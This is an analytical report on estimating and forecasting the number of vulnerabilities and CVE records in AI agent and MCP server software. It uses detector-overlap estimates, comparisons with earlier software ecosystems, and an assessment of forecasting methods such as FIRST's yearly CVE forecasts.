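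Real searches overlap in this way. ToFu flagged 118 of the 273 servers in its study, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119 when it reviewed the code. They flagged 71 servers in common, compared with about 51 if their results had been independent.

Zha and colleagues provide enough data to estimate how many flaws remain unreported. They ran SCAN-MCP and other detectors on the same 100 servers and checked all the results in the same way. SCAN-MCP found 105 confirmed flaws that involve a single tool, and the table compares these with the findings of each of the other detectors.

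| Second search | Flaws confirmed | Shared with SCAN-MCP | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which matches known code patterns | 27 | 22 | 129 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's AI-based scanner | 70 | 27 | 272 |
| A language model without SCAN-MCP's other steps | 58 | 14 | 435 |

The Semgrep estimate is certainly too low, because SCAN-MCP and AI-Infra-Guard together confirmed 148 different flaws, more than the estimated total of 129. Semgrep recognises standard patterns, so it finds mostly easy flaws, and SCAN-MCP had also found 22 of the 27 flaws Semgrep found.

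The other two estimates are more plausible but imprecise. They may be too low for the same reason, or too high because detectors that specialise in different defects overlap less than independent ones would. With an overlap of only 14, chance alone could move the largest estimate by about 160 in either direction. If the true total is between 272 and 435, SCAN-MCP found between a quarter and two-fifths of the single-tool flaws.

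The formula's estimate is far too low for flaws that need several tools. SCAN-MCP confirmed 19 of these flaws, and the language model on its own confirmed six of the same 19. The formula therefore gives a total of exactly 19, but SCAN-MCP found 27 when Zha and colleagues switched off its filters.

By contrast, false reports raise the estimate, because they lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* shows that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true count divided by the share of correct entries in the other list. Before manual checks, 130 reports came only from SCAN-MCP and 191 only from AI-Infra-Guard. If none of the two tools' false reports coincided, using those figures would raise the estimate from 272 to about 920. Capture-recapture is therefore close to useless on unconfirmed alerts.

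Running one program twice doesn't solve the problem either. Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu three times with the same settings and got 436, 428 and 427 candidates, of which only 342 appeared every time. The overlap between pairs of runs implies a total of about 480 to 500 candidates. That total covers only what ToFu can detect in a minute per tool. It leaves out flaws behind a login, for example, because ToFu can't reach that code.

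Estimates of this kind also assume that the total number of flaws is fixed, which may not be true. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) points out that the method suits code that isn't changing, since developers who work fast can add flaws more quickly than they remove them. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited.

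The SCAN-MCP data partly support this view. Without its filters, the program produced 519 reports instead of 150, and analysts confirmed 168 flaws instead of 124. They had to check about eight more reports for each additional flaw. The number of flaws that count as remaining therefore depends on how much checking people are willing to do. For a forecast of the next year or two, it is enough to know that unreported flaws far outnumber the CVEs issued each year, so searchers are unlikely to run out.

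### How many confirmed flaws get a CVE number

Sun and colleagues give the clearest figure. When they published in May 2026, 67 of their 106 confirmed flaws (63%) had CVE numbers. The share may have risen since, because numbering can take months. The team could find and reproduce 63 other CVEs from 2025 and 2026 for MCP servers in the languages its program supports, so one research project can roughly double the record for this kind of software.

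A typical finding is probably less likely to get an identifying number than the flaws Sun and colleagues found, because they had a working exploit for every flaw, reported each one to the developers and helped to coordinate the numbering. The example projects they describe mostly had few stars but active maintainers, which suggests that whether a project is maintained matters more than its size.

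Even active projects may fix a flaw without publishing a record. The developers of a widely used browser-automation server told Zha and colleagues that a reported flaw was out of scope, but the same behaviour was later fixed. Shen and colleagues searched GitHub issues because developers sometimes fix reported flaws silently, without entering them in a vulnerability database.

Developers ignored or disputed 52 of the 221 vulnerabilities that Shen and colleagues collected, and acknowledged another ten without fixing them. Some developers consider the risk part of the product. A developer of LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting language models to data, said that the project's policy generally made database-query flaws ineligible for a CVE, although the flaw under discussion has one (CVE-2024-23751). When developers refuse a CVE, the finder can still get one, but has to persuade another organization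 authorized to assign them.

Abandoned projects may have nobody to confirm a report, publish an advisory or request a CVE number. Kumar and colleagues noticed that some repositories lacked a SECURITY.md file, where GitHub projects normally explain how to report a vulnerability. Of the 1,847 repositories that Ananto and colleagues tried to copy, 69 had been deleted or made private. Researchers also have little reason to spend hours pursuing a CVE number for a program that no longer has users.

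The 63% therefore applies only to flaws that somebody has confirmed and pursued individually. Multiplying it by the 12,500 flaws implied by the SCAN-MCP sample would predict almost 8,000 CVEs, but nobody has confirmed and pursued more than a small fraction of those flaws.

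## What do earlier software ecosystems predict?

Researchers are unlikely to run out of flaws soon enough to slow the publication of new vulnerability records, so the history of older software is a better guide to the pace. A forecaster chooses a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to compare, and takes a base rate from it, such as the usual yearly growth. WordPress plugins, open-source packages and machine-learning frameworks are natural candidates because in each, thousands of outside developers published code faster than anyone could check it. Their vulnerability counts mostly kept growing, often by 30% to 40% a year, and jumped when somebody searched one part of the software systematically. None of these cases reliably shows when growth will level off.

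### WordPress plugins

WordPress is a program for running websites, and plugins add functions such as contact forms and online shops. Like MCP, it has a small core and a very large number of add-ons, many of them written by small teams. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) counts 11,334 new flaws in 2025, with 91% in plugins and only six in the core. Patchstack, a security company that coordinates many of the vulnerability reports, found that 46% of the flaws had no fix when they became public.

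Colorlib, a website that publishes WordPress statistics, lists Patchstack's totals for four years:

| Year | New WordPress flaws | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,528 | |
| 2023 | 5,948 | 31% |
| 2024 | 7,966 | 34% |
| 2025 | 11,334 | 42% |

The count grew by an average of 36% a year, enough to double it in a little over two years. WordPress was 19 years old in 2022, so age alone had not stopped the growth.

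Vulnerability counts for WordPress depend much less on who does the counting than those for AI software. *The World’s Leading Quality WordPress Vulnerability Intelligence Provider* (2025), from the security company Wordfence, gives a 2024 total of 8,233, only 3% above Patchstack's. A WordPress plugin is easy to recognise, whereas TrendAI and Kaspersky had to decide for themselves what counts as AI.

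Counts for shorter periods are much less regular. Patchstack's *2025 mid-year WordPress vulnerability report* (2025) gives 6,700 flaws for the first half of 2025, which leaves about 4,600 of the year's total for the second half, a fall of 31%. Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives 1,857 for the third quarter, 32% fewer than in the second. The next two editions give 2,213 for the fourth quarter and 2,738 for the first quarter of 2026. A trend fitted to those three quarters would show growth of 21% a quarter, although the count had only returned to its level in the second quarter of 2025.

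Relying on one organisation's output is riskier still. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that Patchstack published 1,828 CVEs from January to April 2026, 43% fewer than a year earlier. Wordfence's figures fell only half as steeply, from about 38 flaws a day in the first four months of 2025 to about 30 a day in the first quarter of 2026.

WordPress also shows what happens when researchers turn to a neglected area. They usually study free plugins, because they can read the code without buying it. In 2025 Patchstack deliberately looked at paid plugins and themes, and received 1,983 valid reports about paid or partly paid products, 29% of its total. It rated 59% of the 1,983 as likely targets for automated mass attacks. Largely as a result, researchers found more high-severity WordPress flaws in 2025 than in the previous two years combined. Most searches of agent software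 have likewise covered public repositories. If researchers get access to commercial agent products, a similar jump in reported severe flaws is plausible, even without a decline in code quality.

### JavaScript, Ruby and Python packages

Most agent software is distributed through package registries, so their history applies to it directly, not just by analogy. Of the 295 advisories that Shifat and colleagues studied, 87% concern packages on PyPI, the main Python registry (162), or npm (96).

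*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) examined npm from its start in 2010 to April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages and 609 security advisories. The number of advisories per 10,000 packages rose from two in 2013 to almost eight in 2018, so advisories grew faster than the registry.

Almost half of the advisories came from two campaigns. In January 2017, 141 advisories appeared for packages that downloaded files over an unencrypted connection. Another 120 came from Liang Gong's research on path traversal. Once someone knows how to detect a mistake automatically, checking the whole registry for it takes little extra work. The teams that scanned thousands of MCP servers could likewise add hundreds of records in a few weeks if they requested CVE numbers for everything they found.

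*On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems Dependency Networks* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,118 vulnerabilities in npm packages and 668 in packages from RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, up to April 2020. Exponential growth fit the running total of npm vulnerabilities better than a straight line did (R² of 0.96 against 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). For RubyGems, the straight line fit slightly better (0.94 against 0.90).

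The running total of RubyGems vulnerabilities rises in a straight line, which means about 50 new ones every year. RubyGems is therefore the only package registry here whose yearly count seems to have levelled off. The evidence is weak, since running totals can only rise and most rising curves fit them fairly well. But the contrast with npm makes sense, because Zerouali and colleagues link npm's exponential growth in vulnerabilities to exponential growth in its packages, and npm had eight times as many packages as RubyGems. If the same link holds for agent software, its yearly count will level off only some time after people stop publishing new agent packages at an increasing rate.

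Python resembles npm more than RubyGems. *Empirical Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Python Packages* (Alfadel, Costa and Shihab, 2023) covers 1,396 reports on 698 packages. The number of packages in which a first flaw was found rose from 43 in 2014 to 212 in 2021, or by at least 26% a year, since the 2021 data stop in June. Counting affected packages instead of flaws helps with forecasting because a large audit of one package adds only one to the total.

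### How long flaws stay hidden

Half of the Python flaws were found more than 39 months after the first affected release. Zerouali and colleagues report medians of 31.5 months for npm and 84.4 months for RubyGems, counting only recent flaws in packages still receiving updates. They also summarise an earlier study of 399 npm flaws by Decan and colleagues, which found long delays too.

There are several reasons to doubt that these figures apply directly to agent software. If they did, most flaws written in 2025 would probably surface in 2028 or later.

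The starting dates given for flaws are often too early. One Python entry lists every version of the image library Pillow below 6.2.2 as affected, so Alfadel and colleagues dated the flaw to version 1.0.0. The Python advisory for mcp-server-git has the same problem.

A registry's age also limits the delays that a study can measure. MCP appeared in November 2024, so no flaw in an MCP server can be 39 months old before February 2028. Until then, every study of MCP flaws will find shorter delays than in Python, even if researchers are no faster. For the same reason, delays appear to grow as a registry gets older. Zerouali and colleagues found that delays had lengthened in both registries. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), a study of 31,267 reports on packages in ten programming languages, found that the average lifespan of vulnerabilities rose by 85% between 2017 and early 2025, and that the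 number of reports grew faster than the number of packages. Older code accounts for some of the longer lifespan, and slower discovery may also contribute.

The medians also leave out flaws that nobody has found. If each flaw had the same chance of surfacing every month, and half surfaced within 39 months, about 19% would surface in the first year. At that rate, the roughly 12,500 reproducible flaws implied by the SCAN-MCP sample would have produced about 2,400 findings a year, but TrendAI counted only 95 MCP CVEs in 2025. Part of the gap comes from findings that never received CVE numbers. The rest suggests most of these flaws are surfacing far more slowly than those in the Python study, if they surface at all.

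Whether severe flaws surface sooner depends on whether researchers count malicious packages. Critical flaws took a median of 3.1 months to surface in npm, according to Zerouali and colleagues, and 64 months in Python, according to Alfadel and colleagues. The npm study included malicious packages, which supplied at least 345 of its Critical entries. People tend to notice a package that steals passwords soon after its release. The Python study excluded malicious packages, so its figure is the better guide to accidental mistakes.

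### Machine-learning frameworks and the TensorFlow audit

Machine-learning frameworks, the libraries for building and training models, are the nearest precedent for agent software because many of the same developers use them, interest in them grew suddenly, and much of their code began as research. Like agents, they also load files from strangers.

Google's audits of one such framework, TensorFlow, caused most of the jump in AI-related CVEs in 2021, according to Girnus and colleagues. An audit produces a spike because it compresses years of discovery into a few months. Suppose a framework has 1,000 latent flaws and researchers normally find 5% of them each year. (These numbers are invented.)

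| Year | Found by the usual searching | Found by the audit | Latent flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| 2 | 48 | 300 | 602 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 572 |

The vulnerability count rises to seven times its former level, then falls below that level because the audit removed flaws that others would have found later. Code quality does not decline in the second year, and the framework is safer by the end of it.

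The actual count did not fall back in 2022, so the increase looks more like a step up than a spike. Either the extra searching continued or something else kept the count high. Girnus and colleagues support the first explanation by saying that Google's audits drove the whole period from 2021 to 2023, although they also label 2022 "post-spike normalization". Flaws in graphics hardware, which the total includes, may also have contributed.

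Ordinary trend-fitting cannot distinguish the two in time to be useful. At the end of 2021, a forecaster with TrendAI's four yearly totals (178, 201, 194 and 539) could have chosen any of these methods:

| Method | Forecast for 2022 |
|---|---|
| Treat 2021 as an exception and fit constant growth to 2018–2020 | 217 |
| Assume no change from 2021 | 539 |
| Fit constant growth to all four years | 563 |
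| Repeat the growth of 2021 | About 1,500 |
| *Actual count* | *569* |

Fitting constant growth to all four years came closest for 2022, but mostly by luck. The fit averaged two years of almost no growth with one in which the count nearly tripled to get 39% a year, a rate not seen in any of those years. Extended to 2024, the same curve gives about 1,090, but the actual count was 1,583. Assuming no change was nearly as accurate for 2022 and doesn't require explaining the jump.

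In *An Empirical Analysis of Vulnerabilities in Python Packages for Web Applications*, Ruohonen (2018) tried to use the history of a package's earlier releases to predict whether a given release would be vulnerable, and found that only the recent past helped.

The audit also changed the severity figures. AI-related CVEs rated High or Critical rose from 20 in 2020 to 125 in 2021 and 134 in 2022. Critical ones alone rose from 6 to 12 and then to 37, and most of that increase came in 2022, when the total barely changed.

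Some jumps in published flaws are partly predictable, because people plan searches for flaws in advance. Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks, added a category for AI infrastructure in Berlin in 2025. Girnus and colleagues say that published flaws typically surge after the contest adds a type of product. A forecaster can check contest programmes and announced audits before the year begins.

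Yearly CVE counts for machine-learning frameworks have shown no lasting plateau. TrendAI's growth figures and its forecast for 2026 together imply about 480 CVEs in 2025, when TensorFlow was ten years old, up from about 315 in 2024.

### What happens as code gets older

If developers stopped changing a program, researchers would eventually find most of its discoverable flaws. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) looked for this effect in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They traced each of 140 vulnerabilities published over seven and a half years to the version of the code that introduced it.

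Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported. A type of statistical model used to estimate remaining defects suggested that researchers had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end of the period.

New code changed the overall result. Ozment and Schechter list how many flaws developers repaired while each version was current, and whether each flaw came from the original code or a later addition. The table below compares the first seven versions with the last seven, omitting the middle one.

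| Origin of the flaw | First seven versions | Last seven versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 55 | 29 |
| Code added or changed later | 18 | 31 |
| Total | 73 | 60 |

In OpenBSD, flaws from the original code fell by almost half, but the total fell by only 18%. OpenBSD also changes slowly, with at least 61% of the lines in the final version studied unchanged since the first. In a program that replaces most of its code within a year or two, the improvement in old code would affect only a small part of the total.

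Researchers disagree about whether even stable software improves. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. He found no clear decline in three of the four operating systems he tested. Ozment and Schechter dated vulnerabilities more accurately by examining the code itself, but they studied a project with unusually careful developers. They also acknowledged that vulnerability reports don't show how many people were searching, so the decline they found could reflect fewer searchers as well as fewer flaws.

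Later work offers more evidence that vulnerabilities decline in old code than that programmers improve. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. Both became more secure, but their developers did not necessarily write safer new code. Researchers quoted by Dana (2024), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, likewise found no evidence that open-source developers were introducing significantly fewer flaws over time.

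New software has a temporary advantage, a quiet period before its first vulnerability is published. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) named this period the honeymoon in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, which measured the time from a program's release to the publication of its first four vulnerabilities. Clark, Blaze and Smith, in *Blood in the Water*, point out that this is odd because the first flaws should be the easiest to find. Attackers take considerably longer to find them than to find later flaws, even though the software has usually become sturdier by then.

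New software can go through a quiet period before vulnerabilities are found, because searchers first have to learn how it works. Reused code shortens this period because attackers may already know it. Clark and colleagues concluded that circumstances outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does.

The honeymoon effect implies that, for agent software under three years old, a low vulnerability count in a program's first months is almost no evidence of its quality. The count should rise as researchers become familiar with the program, though constant rewriting could prolong the effect by making some of their knowledge obsolete. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Clark's group which found that Firefox's switch to rapid releases did not necessarily cause more vulnerabilities.

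The few available cases suggest that the quiet period before vulnerabilities are reported is short for agents and depends on how much attention the software gets. Seven months passed between the release of mcp-server-git and Cyata's first report to Anthropic. OpenClaw's burst of advisories came after it suddenly became popular. Agent developers also repeat old mistakes when they use familiar tools such as Git, so a researcher can test for command injection without understanding much of the rest of the program.

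### What each reference class predicts

The next table shows what would happen if agent software followed each precedent. For npm and RubyGems, the severity figures cover the nine most common types of flaw other than malicious packages.

| Reference class | Growth in the count | Plateau | High or Critical | Main defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress | 31% to 42% a year | None by 2025 | No comparable figure | Cross-site scripting (48% in 2024) |
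| npm | Faster than the number of packages | None by 2020 | 59% | Path traversal, cross-site scripting |
| RubyGems | About none | Early, at 50 flaws a year | 29% | Cross-site scripting, denial of service |
| Python packages | At least 26% a year in affected packages | None by 2021 | 30% | Cross-site scripting, denial of service |
| Machine-learning frameworks | Jumps separated by slower years | Temporary, about two years | 33%, counting unscored flaws | Unsafe deserialization, code injection |
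| OpenBSD | Old flaws halve in about four years | Only if most code stays unchanged | Not measured | Memory errors |

The severity column is the least reliable. Staff at the security company Snyk rated the npm, RubyGems and Python flaws, while the agent figures mostly come from GitHub and other CNAs. Campaigns to find particular types of flaw also affect the shares. Zimmermann and colleagues describe campaigns that searched for path-traversal and insecure-download flaws, almost all of which are rated High in npm. Without these two types, the npm figure falls from 59% to 38%.

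Even with that allowance, the 65% that Shifat and colleagues found in AI-related packages is well above most of the precedents. The mix of defects is consistent with this difference. Cross-site scripting made up 19% of the Python reports but at most 6% of the AI-related advisories. Code and command injection, which tend to receive higher severity scores, are among the most common defects in the AI-related advisories.

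### Where the analogy breaks down

Permissions explain much of that difference. An npm package already has all the privileges of the program that installs it, as Zimmermann and colleagues note, so broad access is not new. Agent tools are unusual because their main purpose is often to run commands, edit files or query databases, so a careless line of code is more likely to be next to a dangerous function. A forecast that based severity or defect types on Python or RubyGems would probably be too mild.

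Adoption has also been much faster. By 2018, after eight years, npm had almost eight advisories for every 10,000 packages. TrendAI counted 95 CVEs for 2025, MCP's first full year. If there were about 19,000 MCP repositories, the number Oliveira and Fiser examined, that is 50 per 10,000. Even the strictest count, the 17 records He and colleagues found for 2025, gives 9 per 10,000. The comparison makes npm look better than it should, because npm contains hundreds of thousands of tiny packages that nobody examines. But agent software clearly was not neglected for years as npm was. The whole npm registry had 609 advisories by April 2018, while OpenClaw alone has 401 CVEs.

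WordPress's growth of 31% to 42% is a poor guide to the early years of agentic software, because the data begin when WordPress was already a mature product. TrendAI's agentic category grew by 255% in 2025. The WordPress rate is more useful as an estimate of what growth might slow to.

The effect of AI-written code is harder to judge, because none of the precedents contains much of it. If developers using AI produce more code with the same number of mistakes per line, latent flaws will accumulate faster. Patchstack expects agencies to generate WordPress plugins on demand for individual clients. Flaws in such one-off programs would rarely get CVE numbers, because no other users would need a warning. As AI writes more code, the number of flaws could therefore grow much faster than the number of CVE records.

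AI search is the strongest reason to doubt the old base rates. The delays of three years or more come from a period when people did nearly all the searching and had to learn each program first. A model that can read an unfamiliar repository in minutes removes much of the reason for a quiet period. It can also search an entire registry for almost any known mistake, so jumps could become more frequent.

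Forecasts for agent software therefore shouldn't assume a multi-year delay, the early plateau of RubyGems or the milder severity of Python packages. It is much safer to expect old kinds of mistake to persist, because they did in every registry and already do in agents. It is also reasonable to expect no lasting decline while developers keep adding packages and rewriting old ones.

The pattern of jumps in vulnerability counts has the strongest support, since it appears in npm, paid WordPress plugins and machine-learning frameworks. TrendAI's series allows a rough estimate of how large the jumps are. From 2018 to 2025, AI-related CVEs grew by an average of 43% a year, but the count more than doubled in two of the seven years and grew by an average of only 13% in the other five. A forecast of 43% growth each year would have been within ten percentage points of the actual figure only in 2025.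 A forecaster would do better to estimate growth in ordinary years and jump years separately, along with the probability of a jump. Two in seven is a starting point for that probability, though it is probably too low now that AI has made large searches for vulnerabilities cheap.

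## How are vulnerability counts forecast, and how accurate have the forecasts been?

Most forecasters fit a curve to past counts and extend it. Some also use an early signal, the CVE numbers that CNAs have reserved but not yet published. These methods worked fairly well in 2025, when the best-known forecast was 5% to 9% too low. They failed in 2026, when the year's total will be about twice the same forecaster's central figure and will almost certainly exceed the top of its 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673.

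### Curves that level off

The Alhazmi–Malaiya model, named after the two researchers who proposed it, describes how people discover the flaws in a single program:

> dy/dt = A · y · (B − y)

Here y is the number of flaws found so far, B is the number that people will eventually find, and A sets the speed. The factor y makes discovery accelerate as the program attracts users and researchers learn how it works. The factor B − y slows it down as fewer flaws remain. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve:

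> y(t) = B / (1 + e^(−AB(t − t₀)))

Discovery is fastest at time t₀, when researchers have found half of B.

The early part of the curve contains very little information about B. Suppose researchers have found 10 flaws in a program by the end of year 1 and 20 by the end of year 2. The table fits the curve exactly to those two counts and to three possible counts for year 3. (These numbers are invented.)

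| Found by the end of year 3 | Fitted B | Forecast for the end of year 4 | Forecast for the end of year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 200 | 66 | 182 |
| 39 | 400 | 73 | 319 |
| 40 | No limit | 80 | 1,280 |

One extra flaw in year 3 doubles the estimated total, and with a second the fitted curve has no upper limit. Even so, the forecasts for the following year are fairly close together. The estimate of B becomes reliable only after discovery has slowed. If the middle row is right and a forecaster refits the curve to the counts for years 6, 7 and 8, the estimate stays between about 393 and 405 when the year 8 count changes by one flaw.

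Edwards noted in *Stating the Obvious* (2025) that every S-curve looks like unlimited exponential growth when it is far from its ceiling. MCP is two years old, so vulnerability counts for its servers are probably still at that stage. Like capture-recapture, the S-curve model treats the total number of vulnerabilities as fixed, although new code keeps adding more. An S-curve fitted to agent software today could give a usable forecast for next year, but its ceiling would be almost useless as an estimate of the eventual total.

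### Methods that extend the recent past

Time-series models make no assumption about how many flaws exist. They look for patterns in the counts and continue them. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the current level and updates it with each new count:

> new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old level

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the count has been steady at 5,000 a month, then jumps to 10,000 and stays there. With α = 0.3, the estimated level is 6,500 after one month and about 8,300 after three. Every forecast in that period is too low. Some versions also estimate a trend, but that estimate adjusts to a new slope with a similar delay.

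ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, usually predicts the change in a count from earlier changes and earlier forecast errors. A simple version is:

> change this month = φ × last month's change + θ × last month's error + new error

Software sets φ and θ to fit past counts. If φ is 0.5 and last month's count rose by 200, exactly as forecast, the model predicts a rise of 100.

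ARIMA usually needs 50 to 100 observations, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025). In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, they tried to predict how often individual vulnerabilities would appear in attack tools, scanners and online discussions. With 10 to 15 days of data, ARIMA-type models sometimes predicted negative counts, and their intervals could span many orders of magnitude. They found that even a rolling average does better on very short series. A monthly series for MCP had about 25 observations by December 2026. A weekly series would have about 100, but TrendAI counted 95 MCP CVEs for 2025, an average of fewer than two a week.

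For small counts, a Poisson model is more natural because it can't predict a negative number. It assumes that events occur independently, which makes the variance equal to the mean. Weekly CVE counts vary far more than that. Gamblin found an average of 1,085 a week from January to April 2026, with a standard deviation of 346. A Poisson model with the same average would have a standard deviation of 33. The rising trend explains only a small part of the excess. Much of the rest comes from organizations publishing CVEs in batches. On 25 March, Patchstack, the Linux kernel team and Apple together published 451 of the day's 619 CVEs.

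The negative binomial model allows for this extra variance:

> variance = μ + a · μ²

Here μ is the mean and a measures how much the counts cluster. Gamblin's weekly figures imply that a is about 0.1. TrendAI's figure for agentic AI in 2025 was 263 CVEs. If a were also 0.1 for a year with that expected count, the standard deviation would be about 85 instead of 16. The value of a for agent software could be even larger, given OpenClaw's burst of records.

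Bonhomme and Dulaunoy got more stable results from Poisson models than from ARIMA, but the Poisson forecasts were not reliably accurate. When they hid the most recent data for one vulnerability, the Poisson forecast was too high because the model did not capture a sudden drop in activity. Allowing for more variance would have widened the forecast interval but left its centre too high.

### Reserved CVE numbers as an early signal

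Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, then at the aircraft maker Airbus, looked for information about future CVEs in the numbering system itself. The first method in *Vulnerability Forecasting* estimates how many numbers exist from the highest one published so far. In its standard form, the estimator is:

> N ≈ M + M/k − 1

M is the highest number seen and k is how many numbers have appeared. If four CVEs are public and the highest is number 60, the average gap is 15, so the estimate is 60 + 15 − 1 = 74.

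This estimator assumes that the numbers run consecutively and that each is equally likely to have appeared by now. Neither is true of current CVE numbering, because CNAs reserve some numbers speculatively and never use them, and publish others out of order. For example, *2026年12月2日の脆弱性* (2026), a daily list from the Japanese tracking site 脆弱性ウォッチ, includes CVE-2026-85259, a flaw in Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, and CVE-2026-137286, which is about 52,000 numbers higher.

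With more than 100,000 records already public, the correction M/k − 1 is less than one, so the estimate is effectively the highest CVE number. That was at least 137,286, about a quarter more than the number of CVEs published in 2026 by then. Even if the numbers did run consecutively, the method would count reservations, some of which become records years later or never. *Vulnerability Forecasting* treats the estimator as an indicator, not a good forecast.

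The Airbus researchers measured the delay between reservation and publication so that they could forecast publications from reservations. The median delay was about 52 days, but the mean was 162 because a few numbers took years to be published. One version of their method assigns each unpublished number a probability of being published in the current year. Suppose two of this year's numbers are published, two lower ones are not, and one number from last year is also still unpublished. If 94% of numbers are published in the year they are reserved and 92% of the remainder are published the next year, the forecast for this year is 2 + 2 × 0.94 + 0.92 = 4.8.

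A faster version adapts Little's law, a result from the study of queues. The original law says that the average number of items in a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. The adaptation estimates how many items leave during a chosen period:

> E = (Q + λ) × P(W ≤ window)

Q is the number of reserved CVEs already waiting, λ is the number expected to arrive during the period, and the last term is the share that CNAs publish within a period of that length. In an invented example, if 4,000 are waiting, 20,000 are expected over six months, and CNAs publish 75% within six months, the forecast is 18,000. The formula is rough because it applies the same share to every CVE, even though one reserved in the final week has only days to be published. The researchers also used the queue data as an input to regression models, which can correct a consistent bias.

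The queue helps most when CNAs reserve numbers long before they publish. GitHub reserved the number for the `git_diff` flaw two days before publication, so a forecaster would have had almost no warning. The formula also needs a value for λ, which last year's arrivals predict poorly when discovery suddenly accelerates.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* reports average errors within 3% for forecasts a year ahead. It tests models on past data up to September 2020, using only information available before each forecast. The best monthly model had a typical error of about 17%, compared with 23% for repeating the previous month's count. For three-month totals, the corresponding errors were 10% and 16%. Totals for longer periods are easier to predict because batches of vulnerabilities and the gaps between them partly cancel out.

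The 3% is less impressive than it sounds because the test covered the equivalent of only two or three independent years. The 72 one-year test periods ended ten days apart, so each shared 97% of its days with the next. None of them included a change like that of 2026.

### Why severity is harder to forecast

Gamblin, who also runs a forecasting site, told SC Media that severity scores and defect types are hard to forecast reliably because CNAs don't have to include them. A count of severe flaws can therefore rise just because more flaws have scores.

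In the monthly table in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), High and Critical CVEs rose from 421 in June 2022 to 1,222 in June 2024, almost a threefold increase, while all CVEs rose by only 56%. Over the same period, the share of CVEs without a severity score fell from 61% to 5%. A model fitted only to the High and Critical counts would therefore have overstated the growth in severe flaws, because more of them were being scored. NIST's change of policy in April 2026 could now have the opposite effect.

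### FIRST's forecast for 2025

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of teams that handle cyberattacks, publishes the most widely reported CVE forecasts. Leverett leads its forecasting group. For 2025, FIRST (2025) predicted 45,505 CVEs, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000. Edwards, of the security company Bitsight, fitted a growth curve to weekly counts and simulated the year many times, which gave a 95% interval of 48,675 to 58,956.

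Whether these forecasts succeeded depends on who counted:

| Source of the 2025 total | CVEs | Shortfall of FIRST's 45,505 | In FIRST's range? | In Edwards' interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's monthly table | 47,801 | 4.8% | Yes | No |
| CVE.ICU, Gamblin's counting site | 48,150 | 5.5% | Yes | No |
| Cisco Talos | 48,196 | 5.6% | Yes | No |
| Implied by FIRST's own error figure | About 49,180 | 7.5% | Yes | Yes |
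| Leverett | 49,972 | 8.9% | Borderline | Yes |

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the CVE.ICU total, and Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* gives the next total. FIRST reported an error of 7.48%, which implies about 49,180 CVEs. This agrees with the "more than 49,100" in *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* (Quinn, 2026).

The last row is borderline because FIRST rounded its published range. According to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), Leverett said that the total of 49,972 had passed the upper mark on 31 December, although it was 28 below the rounded figure of 50,000. FIRST's forecast was therefore reasonable, though every counter's total was above its central estimate. It was also more accurate than repeating the 2024 total, which would have been 15% too low in TrendAI's data.

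### Two baselines for 2026

FIRST then changed its method to allow for counts further above its central forecast. For 2026, FIRST (2026) forecast a median of 59,427 vulnerabilities, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673. Extending the average growth from 2020 to 2025 would have given nearly the same central figure, about 57,500.

The 7.48% error for 2025 most likely came from the old method and so is not evidence for the new one, because Leverett described the change of method as a response to the 2025 result. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) nevertheless attributes the error to the new method.

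The lower bound is the median divided by 1.98, and the upper bound is the median multiplied by 1.98. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale would produce these bounds. If FIRST used such a curve, its forecast implied about a one-in-three chance that 2026 would have fewer CVEs than 2025, even though the count had risen every year since 2020. The chance of more than 100,000 would have been about one in ten. Leverett put the chance of exceeding the upper bound, about 118,000, at 10%, but a 90% interval with equal tails leaves only 5% above it. The release also mentions "continued growth", but its medians for 2027 (51,018) and 2028 (53,289) are both below its median for 2026.

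On his own page, Gamblin gives FIRST's February forecast as 43,757, not 59,427. The lower figure is the sum of twelve monthly forecasts, which range from 3,320 to 3,876. The totals probably differ because the monthly forecasts come from a separate model. They could also differ because monthly medians don't necessarily sum to the yearly median. If each month has a small chance of a very high count, the yearly median will be higher than that sum. A forecast of 43,757 implied that the number of CVEs would fall in 2026.

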